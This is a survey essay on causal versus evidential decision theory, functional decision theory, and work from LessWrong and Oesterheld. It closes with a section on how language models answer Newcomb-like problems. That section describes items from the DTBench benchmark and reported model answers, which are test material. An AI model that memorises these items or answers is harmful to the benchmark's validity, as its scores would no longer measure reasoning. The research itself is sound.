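A companion case, Betting on the Laws, is harder for CDT. Alice has strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, L. She must affirm or deny L, and all she wants is to be right. The distant past and L together entail which she will do. If she does the opposite, L must be false.

| | Past and L entail that she affirms | Past and L entail that she denies |
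|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | Very probably right | Certainly wrong |
| Deny L | Certainly right | Very probably wrong |

In each column, denying L gives her a better chance of being right. She can't influence which column she is in, so CDT appears to tell her to deny something she firmly believes. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this is the wrong answer and regards the case as the real challenge.

The difficulty comes from the counterfactuals. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if determinism is true and Alice had chosen differently, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. Causal decision theorists usually hold the past fixed. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that they should let it vary, and Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives Ahmed's preferred answer to both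 bets. Schwarz is uneasy about this because, on Dorr's view, the past would have been better if Alice had taken Bet 2, but not because she took it, and it is unclear why that should count in favour of the bet.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe growing pressure to give up either CDT or the idea that agents who take determinism seriously still face choices. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by comparing laws to predictors and by considering how an agent's opinions change as she decides. Schwarz is tempted to say that CDT makes no recommendation in either case, but this is an awkward defense of a theory of choice, because almost everyone can see what Alice should say about L.

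### Betting on entangled particles

Ahmed's next case relies on statistics that physicists have confirmed in experiments. A source sends two entangled particles to two detectors, one to each. Each detector has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The readings always match when the switches are on the same setting, but match only a quarter of the time when the settings differ.

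An agent chooses two different settings and then bets on the readings. A correct bet on a match pays $2, and a correct bet on a difference pays $1. A bet on a match is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and a bet on a difference is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so under EDT she bets on a difference.

Ahmed argues that CDT can lead her to bet on a match. He thinks CDT has to treat the detectors' readings as independent if neither detector influences the other. Independent readings could always match on the same setting only if each setting already had a definite reading. With three settings and two possible readings, at least two settings must then share a reading, so the probabilities of a match for the three pairs of settings add up to at least 1. If m is the lowest of these probabilities, one of the other two must be at least (1 − m)/2. A bet on a match with that pair has a U of at least 1 − m, and no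 bet on a difference has a U above 1 − m. So CDT always permits some bet on a match, although the statistics show that such bets do worse.

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, consider eight hypotheses about what explains the EPR correlations, named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. They find that CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics on three of them. Each of the three leaves some correlation without a causal explanation, either between the switch settings and the earlier state of the particles, between the two readings, or between the setting of one detector and the reading on the other. They argue that anyone who gives any of the three a probability above zero has strong reasons to reject CDT. They concede that the conflict doesn't arise on any version of the Many Worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

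Harper, who co-wrote the 1978 paper, replied to Ahmed with Koberinski and Dunlap in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* They point out that Ahmed's independence assumptions imply a limit on the correlations, which John Bell derived in 1964 and experiments have violated. An agent who accepts that the readings are independent will bet badly even under EDT, and one who thinks they are correlated without a cause has already rejected their independence. An agent who follows CDT should use the chances that quantum mechanics predicts. Her choice of bet neither influences the readings nor gives her evidence about them, so V and U agree.

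Ahmed had tried to block this reply in a footnote, where he suggested that the chances relevant to CDT measure causal influence in a single run of the experiment, and so needn't match the long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's proof already allows the chances to vary from run to run, provided the switch settings are independent of that variation. Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, doubts that any kind of chance measures causal influence. He imagines that someone offers a bet that the readings match after a run in which both switches were on setting 3. The bet has no influence on the readings, but it would be absurd to put the chance of a match at one half when the detectors must already agree.

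These replies defeat the quantum argument, but Koberinski and colleagues' version has a drawback. They say CDT should take account of all lawlike dependencies, causal or not. In Betting on the Past, the laws also connect Alice's choice with the past, so the same principle seems to favour Bet 2. Schwarz's version needs only the chance of a match if the agent were to set the switches in a given way.

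### Who ends up richer?

Ahmed's main argument about Newcomb's problem itself is that people who take one box end up richer. CDT therefore seems to recommend an option that anyone can foresee will do worse.

Gibbard and Harper had replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), but he asked whether defenders of EDT must accept that a predictor could do this openly. Suppose it promises to leave the million only if it predicts whichever choice has the lower V. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of the million and so has the higher V. The same contradiction arises if it is taking both. If the two are tied, the predictor leaves nothing, so taking both is worth $1,000 more and they aren't tied. So no predictor can keep the promise. By the standard of V, then, the choice that the agent expects to bring riches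 can't be irrational, and a one-boxer can consistently reject Gibbard and Harper's reply. Lewis, who favored taking both boxes, called the result a standoff.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz traces the standoff to a disagreement about which people face the same choice. Ahmed compares one-boxers with two-boxers because they had the same information. Schwarz compares only people for whom everything outside their control was the same, including the contents of the opaque box, and among them, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. He admits that he and Ahmed can each justify their comparison only by assuming their own theory.

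He also describes a case from Frank Arntzenius in which EDT leads to losses. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Whichever she hears, EDT favors the Red Sox, because she would win $2 rather than $1 or lose $1 rather than $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Under CDT she bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

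Ahmed replies that, given what the predictor has told the bettor, betting on the Red Sox has the better expected return every time, so EDT doesn't do foreseeably worse. Schwarz objects that Ahmed calculates what is foreseeable from the bettor's conditional probabilities when she chooses, which is just how EDT evaluates acts.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a case with no predictor. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. He sees a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails, and green with probability 0.9 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a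 red light.

If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does, he may be in the second round, seeing a light that he rigged in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one round's light bright and the other's dim, to avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are identical. Suppose John sees a dim red light. People who never pay see one at some point in 90% of tails cases and 10% of heads cases. For people who pay, the figures are 94.5% and 14.5%, so John's probability of torture if he pays is 0.945/(0.945 + 0.145), or about 0.867.

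Under EDT, John should pay if he dreads torture enough. But the coin has already landed, and the kidnappers torture people who pay just as often as people who don't. John would be spending money to make bad news more common and so less informative. CDT and functional decision theory both recommend not paying, though functional decision theory, like EDT, recommends taking one box. The tickle defense can't help because the evidence comes from what John does, whatever he feels beforehand.

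The memory loss makes this case strange too, though Isaacs and Levinstein say that a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike could replace it. The case is more damaging to EDT than Newcomb's problem, because here those who follow EDT end up poorer and get nothing in return. Even judged by V, John would prefer a plan of never paying if he evaluated it before seeing any light.

### Newcomb insurance

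The causal answer to the argument about riches relies on the principle that you shouldn't do something if you know that an identifiable alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed argues that causal decision theorists can't apply this principle consistently.

In the first stage of Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. In the second stage, before she learns what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz sets out the total payoffs in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*.

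| Choices in the two stages | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Because the predictor is reliable, an agent who follows CDT bets at the second stage that the prediction was right. Suppose she foresees this at the first stage and thinks the predictor more likely than not expected her to take both boxes. Taking both then has the higher U, and she ends up with $25. She could have had $75, whatever the predictor expected, by taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong. If she takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, she gets $50 less, whatever the predictor expected, than if she had taken both and bet that it was wrong.

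An agent who follows EDT also takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, and she can expect to leave with $125. But she never accepted the principle. Ahmed argues that causal decision theorists use it to defend taking both boxes and then violate it over two choices.

Weirich replies that they can accept it for single choices and reject it for sequences. An agent directly controls only the choice in front of her and controls a sequence through its separate choices, so the sequence is rational if each of them is. This is a principled distinction, but it means that CDT must count as rational a sequence that is certain to leave the agent $50 worse off than another available sequence.

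Schwarz argues that a good version of CDT avoids the $25 outcome. If the agent becomes confident that she'll take one box, she also becomes confident that the predictor expected it, and taking one box then has the higher U. Taking both boxes is stable in the same way, but worse. Schwarz thinks she should settle on taking one box, which gives her $125.

Ahmed's Psycho-Insurance problem challenges this reply. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor expected it and wins her $1 otherwise. She can then bet that the predictor was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 for certain. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that she should settle on not pressing and can then expect to win $0.50. He concedes that a version of CDT that permits any stable choice may allow the sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021),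 in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, later constructed other bets of this kind.

### Dicing with Death

CDT seems to give no stable answer to some problems. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the predicted city. *Death in Damascus*, an online introduction, explains that if the man sees himself deciding to stay, he should think he would be safe in Aleppo, and if he sees himself fleeing, he should think he will die because he fled.

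In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed added a third option. For a small fee, the man can let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how it will land. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, tossing the coin has a V of 5 minus the fee, and choosing either city has a V of about 0. But if the man is undecided and thinks Death equally likely to be in each city, choosing either city has a U of 5, and tossing the coin has a U of 5 minus the fee. According to CDT, then, it seems he should not pay for the coin, even though it gives him his best chance of survival.

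In his post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that the result depends on whether Death can predict how the man's indecision will end. If Death can't, staying undecided is as good as tossing a coin and costs nothing, so CDT does better than EDT. If Death can, no option is stable. Staying undecided means certain death, but once the man is sure he'll toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves the fee. Schwarz suggests that CDT either gives no advice here or needs an extra rule, such as choosing the best of the unstable options, which is the coin. He finds this a little awkward, and it is a substantial concession, since the extra rule gives Ahmed's answer.

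Ahmed has another argument against causal decision theorists who add rules for unstable cases. In a case of Egan's, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but probably only a psychopath would press it. Many causal decision theorists think she should not press it. Ahmed adds a second button that does the same thing for a small cost, and pressing it is no evidence of psychopathy. CDT ranks the second button above doing nothing, and the first button, which is free, above the second. If CDT also ranks doing nothing above the first button, its ranking is circular. Weirich accepts the circular ranking because he thinks a change in the available options can change the reasons for preferring one to another.

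### Newcomb problems that could really happen

Ahmed wrote that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem, even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Schwarz notes that the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Neal disagrees in his paper of August 2026. With the usual prizes, V is higher for taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and ordinary statistical patterns could be enough to reach that accuracy. In Neal's setup, a predictor examines participants and may use facts about their history, such as their age or grades. Someone then fills the boxes, and participants have plenty of time to think. They must know how accurate the predictor is, and nothing else they know about themselves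 can change that estimate much. Otherwise their self-knowledge could screen off the choice from the prediction, as it does in the tickle defense. Neal argues that present technology could meet these conditions, though cost and ethics make it unlikely that anyone will run the experiment.

Koberinski and colleagues describe a smaller version of the same idea. A personality test determines whether a closed box contains $1,000, and an open box contains $50. If the test is right 60% of the time, V is $600 for taking only the closed box and $450 for taking both.

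Neal thinks that one should clearly take both boxes in such concrete cases. He also describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, meant to connect the standard one with everyday causal reasoning. He argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles this version more closely than the standard one, so defecting is rational there. His examples weaken the complaint that our intuitions about Newcomb's problem are unreliable because nothing like it could happen. But the disagreement remains, because one-boxers would still leave with more money on average, and Ahmed could still ask why that doesn't matter.

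Neal gives a different answer for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that it could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious if consciousness depends only on how a mind functions. A participant couldn't then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the million to be in the box, so CDT also recommends taking only one box.

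Neal holds that Newcomb insurance, unlike the standard Newcomb problem, can't occur without fantastic methods of this kind. With them, CDT may have no stable answer at first, but he argues that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

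## Evidential decision theory on LessWrong and in Caspar Oesterheld's work

Surveys find that more philosophers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem than take one, and specialists in decision theory are especially likely to take both. A 2013 survey of more than a thousand users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, found one-boxing about nine times as popular as two-boxing. Most of the forum's best-known work on decision theory nevertheless argues against EDT. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects both EDT and causal decision theory, and wants a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case.

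### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present such a theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organization. They judge a decision theory by how well its followers do on average. By that standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the smoking lesion case. Gibbard and Harper had treated the two cases as alike, holding that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

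Functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function that turns her beliefs and goals into acts. According to FDT, she should choose the output that would have the best results, counting its effects through everything that computes or accurately predicts the function.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute or predict anything, so her chance of cancer stays the same when she imagines smoking.

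Yudkowsky had earlier supported this distinction with a thought experiment about contracts. An agent who follows CDT will sign a contract to take one box if she can do so before the predictor examines her, because signing makes the million more likely. She will refuse to sign a contract never to smoke, because that wouldn't improve her health. The two cases therefore differ even by the standards of CDT. But the difference concerns only what to do in advance, so causal decision theorists can accept it and still take both boxes.

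Yudkowsky and Soares care about this partly because of AI. Programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so AI systems may regularly deal with copies of themselves, or with people who act on predictions of what the systems will do. Two copies that follow CDT will defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

FDT needs an account of what would be different if a function gave an output it does not in fact give. This is like asking what else would change if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for discovering these dependencies. They draw them in by hand in their examples, so the theory's good results depend partly on their judgment about what counts as a prediction. In a critical review, Schwarz also rejects their use of average winnings as the standard for judging decision theories.

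### Blackmail and cosmic rays

The smoking lesion is a weak part of the case against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to be accurate, the agent must live among people who decide differently from her without knowing that they do, and she must not know her own desires either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defense answers the smoking lesion objection to EDT.

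They rely instead on XOR blackmail, a case from Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, she can be sure that there are no termites if she pays and that there are termites if she refuses, so V is −1,000 for paying and −1,000,000 for refusing. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

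The tickle defense doesn't help, because even perfect knowledge of her motives leaves paying as excellent news about the house. A defender of EDT can change when the agent calculates V. An "updateless" agent acts on the policy that looked best before she received her latest information. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives:

V(policy of paying) = −1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

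V(policy of refusing) = −1,000,000p

Refusing is better, and updateless EDT and FDT both recommend it. The same change deals with Isaacs and Levinstein's kidnapping case. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes choose an act that looks worse given everything she now knows.

Another of their cases concerns an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain she will take $1, taking $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so under EDT she takes $1. This is a real flaw, but a narrower one than the blackmail case suggests, because EDT permits this foolish habit but doesn't require it. An agent who starts out expecting to take $100 will regard taking $1 as evidence of a ray, and will take $100.

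### Defenses of EDT on the forum

A 2011 LessWrong post applied the tickle defense to King Solomon, who can find out by introspection whether he has charisma. A commenter objected that the same introspection would lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Eells welcomed that result, but most one-boxers on the forum would lose their reason for preferring EDT.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, criticized EDT in "Smoking Lesion Steelman" (2017). He repaired the smoking case by describing an agent that acts on its preferences but can't inspect them, so the tickle defense doesn't apply. He argued that CDT handles this case correctly and that even updateless EDT does not. Eells had complained that it is contrived to make agents uncertain about their own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agreed. The assumption is less contrived for a program, which may have no access to its own code.

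Johannes Treutlein, in "Did EDT get it right all along?" (2017), defended EDT's verdict in medical cases, which almost everyone else finds embarrassing. In his example, Omega, the forum's usual name for a perfect predictor, created you after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would take one box in this situation, and it put a million in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made you a two-boxer and left the box empty. Treutlein thinks you should take one box. The coin, like the lesion, is a common cause of the act and the outcome, so he concludes that EDT is right in medical cases too.

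The example is effective because the coin completely determines the choice, and nobody in the story ever takes both boxes and finds the million. Real medical correlations have many exceptions, so Treutlein's example gives less support to someone who abstains from smoking because of a loose statistical link. Another post, *Is EDT correct?*, is about whether EDT ever goes wrong once it has the tickle defense. It describes a possible counterexample in which a law of physics influences both whether an agent chews gum and how many planets exist, but the tickle defense seems to handle this case too.

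### Cooperating with distant agents

Caspar Oesterheld has done the most sustained work in this tradition. His *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer without communicating. A player who cooperates gives every other player $2, and a player who defects gets $5 for herself. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

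Under CDT a player defects, since that leaves her $5 better off whatever the others do. But suppose the players think alike. Let c be the probability that any given other player cooperates if she does, and d the probability if she defects. Then

V(cooperate) = 38c

V(defect) = 5 + 38d

Cooperating has the higher V if c exceeds d by more than about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

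Oesterheld thinks the idea seldom matters on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices. In one of his examples, a postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice then adds almost nothing to what you know about theirs, so the reason to cooperate disappears.

The situation changes if the universe is large enough to contain many other agents beyond our reach, some of whom reason as we do. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little suffering left nearby. You could reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 by your values, or do something worth 100 to distant agents who value art and happy societies. One of those agents may face the reverse choice. If you promote her values, that is evidence that agents like her promote yours.

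No signal passes between you and the agents elsewhere, so CDT gives the correlation no weight. An agent who follows CDT could bind herself to cooperate with copies that someone makes of her later, because she would influence those copies, but this doesn't extend to agents who already exist elsewhere. The argument therefore requires a non-causal theory, though not necessarily EDT, and Oesterheld intends it to work under most non-causal theories. He says he finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those for it. He also favors updatelessness, but he doesn't choose a replacement for CDT in this paper.

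He must answer the objection that anyone who reasons this way must also give up smoking. His example is a gene that causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, while chewing gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewers die more often overall only because most of them have the gene.

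Oesterheld replies that the correlation in medical cases comes from a common cause, whereas agents who share a decision procedure are logically connected. Under theories such as FDT, an agent can act on the second kind of correlation and ignore the first. Someone who follows plain EDT can't give that answer, so Oesterheld adds a version of the tickle defense. The people in the study presumably chewed gum because they felt like it. If you decide against gum after reading the study and calculating V, your reasoning explains your decision, much as a sprinkler explains a wet lawn without any rain, so your abstaining is little evidence about your genes. He also wrote a separate paper on the argument, "Understanding the Tickle Defense in Decision Theory".

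The proposal for cooperation depends on how much one person's choice reveals about the choices of distant strangers. Oesterheld argues that weak correlations suffice when there are enough agents. If your cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, you can expect ten million more cooperators. He also argues that agents with very different values could use the same decision theory, so the correlation need not be limited to near-copies of you who already share your values. This makes some correlation plausible but doesn't show how strong it is, and he acknowledges that the general principles of how decisions correlate are hard to pin down. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. In its *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists work on the idea up to 2025 and says the topic is not currently one of its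 research priorities.

### The seller with two boxes

Oesterheld's best-known argument against CDT does not involve distant agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. The seller has already predicted what she will do and put $3 in each box it predicted she would not buy. Its predictions about people who buy a box are right 75% of the time.

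| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2. She can't influence the contents, so

U(buy box 1) = 3(1 − p₁) − 1

U(buy box 2) = 3(1 − p₂) − 1

Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, these two values add up to at least $1, and at least one of them must be $0.50 or more. Refusing is worth $0, so CDT recommends buying a box. But whichever box she buys, the probability that it contains $3 is only 0.25, so V is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Buyers lose $0.25 on average, and EDT recommends refusing.

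In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can say that two-boxers leave poor because the predictor gave them a worse choice. That answer is weaker here, because everyone can refuse to buy, and refusing costs nothing whatever the seller predicted. The causal decision theorist can still point out that some box is always worth more than its price, and that when a buyer loses, her mistake was to buy the wrong box, since the other would have made her $2. But she has no way of finding the right box, because the seller's prediction tends to match her choice.

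Letting her deliberate until her opinions settle, which was Schwarz's answer to Ahmed's Psycho-Insurance, doesn't help either. As she leans towards box 1, she should become more confident that it is empty, and box 2 starts to look better. But the inequality holds for any probabilities she could have, so at every stage some box looks worth at least $0.50 more than refusing. If she instead picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, she gains at least $0.50 on average. The argument therefore works only against buyers who can't randomize, or whose randomizing the seller can predict.

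The case is less exotic than Newcomb's problem. It resembles a bet on rock-paper-scissors, at slightly generous odds, against someone who is good at predicting your moves. You should decline the bet even though you know that some move would win.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the buyer is sure to lose money. The day before the sale, after making its prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT foresees that she will otherwise buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average. She can't choose tomorrow's act today, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept the money by refusing the offer and then not buying a box.

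Demski had reached a similar conclusion in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. He argued that a bettor can exploit an agent who follows CDT when her causal expected value for an act differs from her expected value conditional on performing it. These results are harder for defenders of CDT to explain away than Newcomb's problem, but they don't show that EDT is correct. Agents who follow EDT also lose money, in Arntzenius's baseball case and in XOR blackmail.

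### What language models choose

In 2024, Oesterheld and several coauthors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test language models. The benchmark is now called DTBench, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory recommends. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box.

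*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the questions to measure how similar two models are, and gives some examples. One attitude question is whether exact copies should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One capability question is whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The mask is worth buying if she follows ordinary EDT. Without it, she would take both boxes if she saw the million, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the million out.

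The 2024 study found that models were more likely to take one box if they answered more capability questions correctly or scored higher on general tests. In 2026 the benchmark's makers reported that capability still correlated with favoring EDT's answers over CDT's, at 0.8 across all the models they tested and 0.97 among Anthropic's. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement.

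The correlation may be due to the models' training data rather than to better reasoners recognizing that CDT is wrong. Commenters on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a 2025 post, noticed that models called the predictor "Omega", which suggests that the models had learned the problem from LessWrong.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that seven leading models all took one box. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) The author then cut the million to $1,001. DeepSeek's model calculated that with a 99% accurate predictor, one box is worth 0.99 × 1,001 = $990.99 and both are worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = $1,010.01. It switched to taking both. Grok did the same calculation but stayed with one box, which the author considered more principled. But these figures are V, so EDT recommends switching, and so does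 FDT. A model that still takes one box at those stakes and that accuracy is not following CDT, EDT or FDT.

All the models that answered the smoking question said they would smoke, which the author took as a sign of FDT. EDT with the tickle defense gives the same pair of answers, so the test doesn't distinguish the two theories. DTBench has much the same limitation. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer to 13 of them. One was a disguised smoking lesion in which Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining, although both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking. Models answer more clearly when researchers ask them directly which theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times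 out of 100.

Training can move these attitudes in either direction. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) proved that an agent who learns to repeat whatever has gone well for her ends up following EDT. One-boxers find the million, so such an agent learns to take one box. In the Kimi experiment, a different way of scoring success had the opposite effect. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself, in which cooperating in effect meant giving up one point so that the other player gained two. They sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

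If half of the answers cooperate, a cooperator scores −1 + 2 × 7/15, or about −0.07, and a defector scores 2 × 8/15, or about 1.07. Defectors score above the average of 0.5, so training favors defection, even though a group in which everyone cooperated would average 1. This scoring compares answers that face nearly the same opponents, which is close to the comparison Schwarz prefers in the argument over who ends up richer. Oesterheld's learner instead compares what followed each of its own choices, which is the kind of comparison Ahmed makes.

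After training, Kimi named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The experiment was designed to produce the effect with few resources, and it gives no estimate of how strong the effect would be in the training of commercial models. The change in attitude depended heavily on wording. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training.
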